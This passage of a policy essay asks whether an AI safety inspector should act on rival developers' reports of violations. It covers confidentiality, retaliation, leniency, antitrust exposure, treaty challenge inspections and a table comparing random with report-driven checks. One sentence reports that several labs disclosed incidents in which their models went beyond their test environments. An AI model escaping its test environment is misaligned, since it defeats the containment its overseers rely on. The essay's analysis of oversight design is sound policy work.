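Confidentiality makes the largest difference in the worked example, and it may be the hardest condition to meet. Newspapers reported the FTC's inquiry while the agency was still preparing its demands for documents. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) notes that the agency hadn't disclosed the scope of the inquiry and that an inquiry doesn't mean the companies will face charges. A nervous customer may not wait to find out whether they will. If a competitor's complaint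 could produce the same headlines, it would be worth making whether or not it was true.

Permanent inspectors would make it easier to investigate a rival's report in secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. An evaluator who already works in the building can follow up a rival's report by looking at a few more records. Nobody outside needs to know, and the company itself may not realise it has been accused.

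The accuser can still break the secrecy by going to the press. An inspector could respond by denying any reward and protection from retaliation to a developer that makes its accusation public. This would be unfair to a developer that went public because the inspector had ignored it, so the inspector should also have a deadline, after which the accuser can speak publicly without losing either. A deadline also protects customers, who might otherwise unknowingly use a dangerous model during a confidential check that lasts a year.

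### Protection and leniency

The inspector can protect an accuser by concealing the accuser's identity, but this may not work when only a few companies could have known about the violation. An accused company that can guess who reported it might cut off the accuser's access to its models or to computing capacity. SB 53 bars employers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, but it doesn't protect a company that reports a competitor.

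Preventing retaliation against accusers would be much cheaper than paying them more to report despite it. In the worked example, retaliation costs the accuser $15 million and raises the threshold from 16% to 76%. To bring it back to 16%, the inspector would have to offer a reward of about $94 million for a confirmed report. The inspector could instead prevent the retaliation, for example by making random checks so that a visit doesn't reveal a report.

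An accuser that has committed the same breach faces a similar cost. Suppose that reporting the rival creates a 50% chance that the inspector also examines the accuser and fines it $30 million. The expected cost is again $15 million, so the threshold is again 76%. Immunity for the accuser's own breach would bring the threshold back to 16%.

This situation may be common among AI developers. By the time Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord, all three had disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments, Mascellino reports. Leniency would help, provided the accuser came forward before a check began. But the accord has no fines to waive, so a developer with something to confess would mainly fear bad publicity and investigations by other authorities, and the inspector can't promise immunity from either.

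### Antitrust law and talks between developers

Developers also need to know that they can discuss safety rules without breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders replied in agreement.

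Amodei had asked the US government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin the work. The lawsuit shows that even public statements of agreement can lead to a legal claim, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei or Altman was right.

Reports to a public authority should be less exposed to antitrust claims. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A developer that tells an inspector what it knows about a rival isn't agreeing with anyone to sell less or work more slowly. The risk is greater if developers notify each other directly and then decide together what to do.

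Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, discusses a scheme in which developers would tell competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would pause until they had dealt with the danger. This might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. Cautious companies may avoid even cooperation that would survive a legal challenge, because they don't want to be sued.

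Unclear antitrust law affects how much of the British drug industry's system AI developers could copy. That system requires a company to talk to its rival before complaining, which filters out weak cases. But private talks between AI developers about each other's unreleased models would be riskier until the law is clearer. Rivals could also use the talks to agree not to report each other. AI developers could instead send the complaint to the inspector first and hold any talks with the inspector present.

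Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Congress could copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cybersecurity threats. The Department of Justice and the FTC could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for its view of a specific plan before carrying it out. An exemption for reporting should cover what developers tell the inspector but not joint decisions about prices or release dates.

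### Challenge inspections between countries

Reports between American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors, and an American inspector has no right to enter a Chinese laboratory. Arms control treaties deal with a similar problem through challenge inspections, which one country demands at a site in another because it suspects a violation.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose using challenge inspections in a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above a certain size and require anyone with more than about $500,000 worth of advanced AI chips to keep them in monitored facilities. The inspections would help find hidden chips, along with whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and the monitoring of electricity use. A rule about chips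 is easier to check than a rule about how carefully a company tests its models, since an inspector can visit a building and count the chips.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand challenge inspections of one another since 1997. Its executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, and can consider making a country that abuses the system pay towards the cost. These rules resemble a penalty for refuted reports. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, which shows that a right to accuse a rival can go unused for decades. Members may have had no good evidence, or may have feared a diplomatic quarrel or a demand in return.

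Baker and colleagues give more attention to people inside AI projects than to rivals. Three of the six ways they propose to verify an agreement rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and could start soon, while many of the technical methods don't exist yet. It is uncertain how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An inspector could use a rival's report to decide whom to interview.

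### The case against relying on rivals

Critics could reasonably argue that an inspector should ignore competitors and use auditors, whistleblowers and random checks. Competitors see little of each other's internal work, have a lot to gain from false accusations and may keep silent about real violations.

Officials may distrust the companies' motives anyway. Walker reports Ferguson's view that AI companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. A reporting channel could have the same effect if large developers used it to subject small ones to repeated investigations. The cost of responding to an investigation could ruin a start-up, but a $5 million penalty would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

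These are strong arguments against punishing a company because its rival accused it, but weaker ones against using reports to decide what to inspect. Suppose an inspector is responsible for 200 commitments, developers have broken 20 of them, and the inspector has time for 20 checks a year.

| How the inspector chooses what to check | Violations found | Innocent cases checked |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 18 |
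| From reports covering 60% of violations and 20% of innocent cases | 5 | 15 |
| From reports covering 60% of violations and 5% of innocent cases | 11 | 9 |

Even in the second row, where three out of four reports are false, an inspector who follows the reports finds more than twice as many violations as one who chooses companies at random, and inspects fewer innocent companies. The accuser's honesty doesn't affect the verdict, because the inspector decides each case on what the check finds. If the reports were worthless, the inspector would do no worse than with random checks, as long as competitors couldn't use false reports to steer attention away from themselves.

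That last condition is a weakness, because a developer with something to hide could use up all 20 checks by flooding the inspector with complaints about others. The inspector can reduce this risk by choosing some checks at random and limiting how many reports each developer can file in a year. With ten random checks and ten based on the weaker reports, the inspector would find three or four violations instead of five. The random checks would also show how many violations competitors fail to report, so the inspector wouldn't have to guess what a lack of reports meant.

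Rivals' reports are most useful for directing inspections when the inspector can examine any company thoroughly but only a few at a time. An inspector with permanent staff inside every company and time to check everything would learn little from the reports, while one who can't get inside at all would have to take the accuser's word or do nothing.
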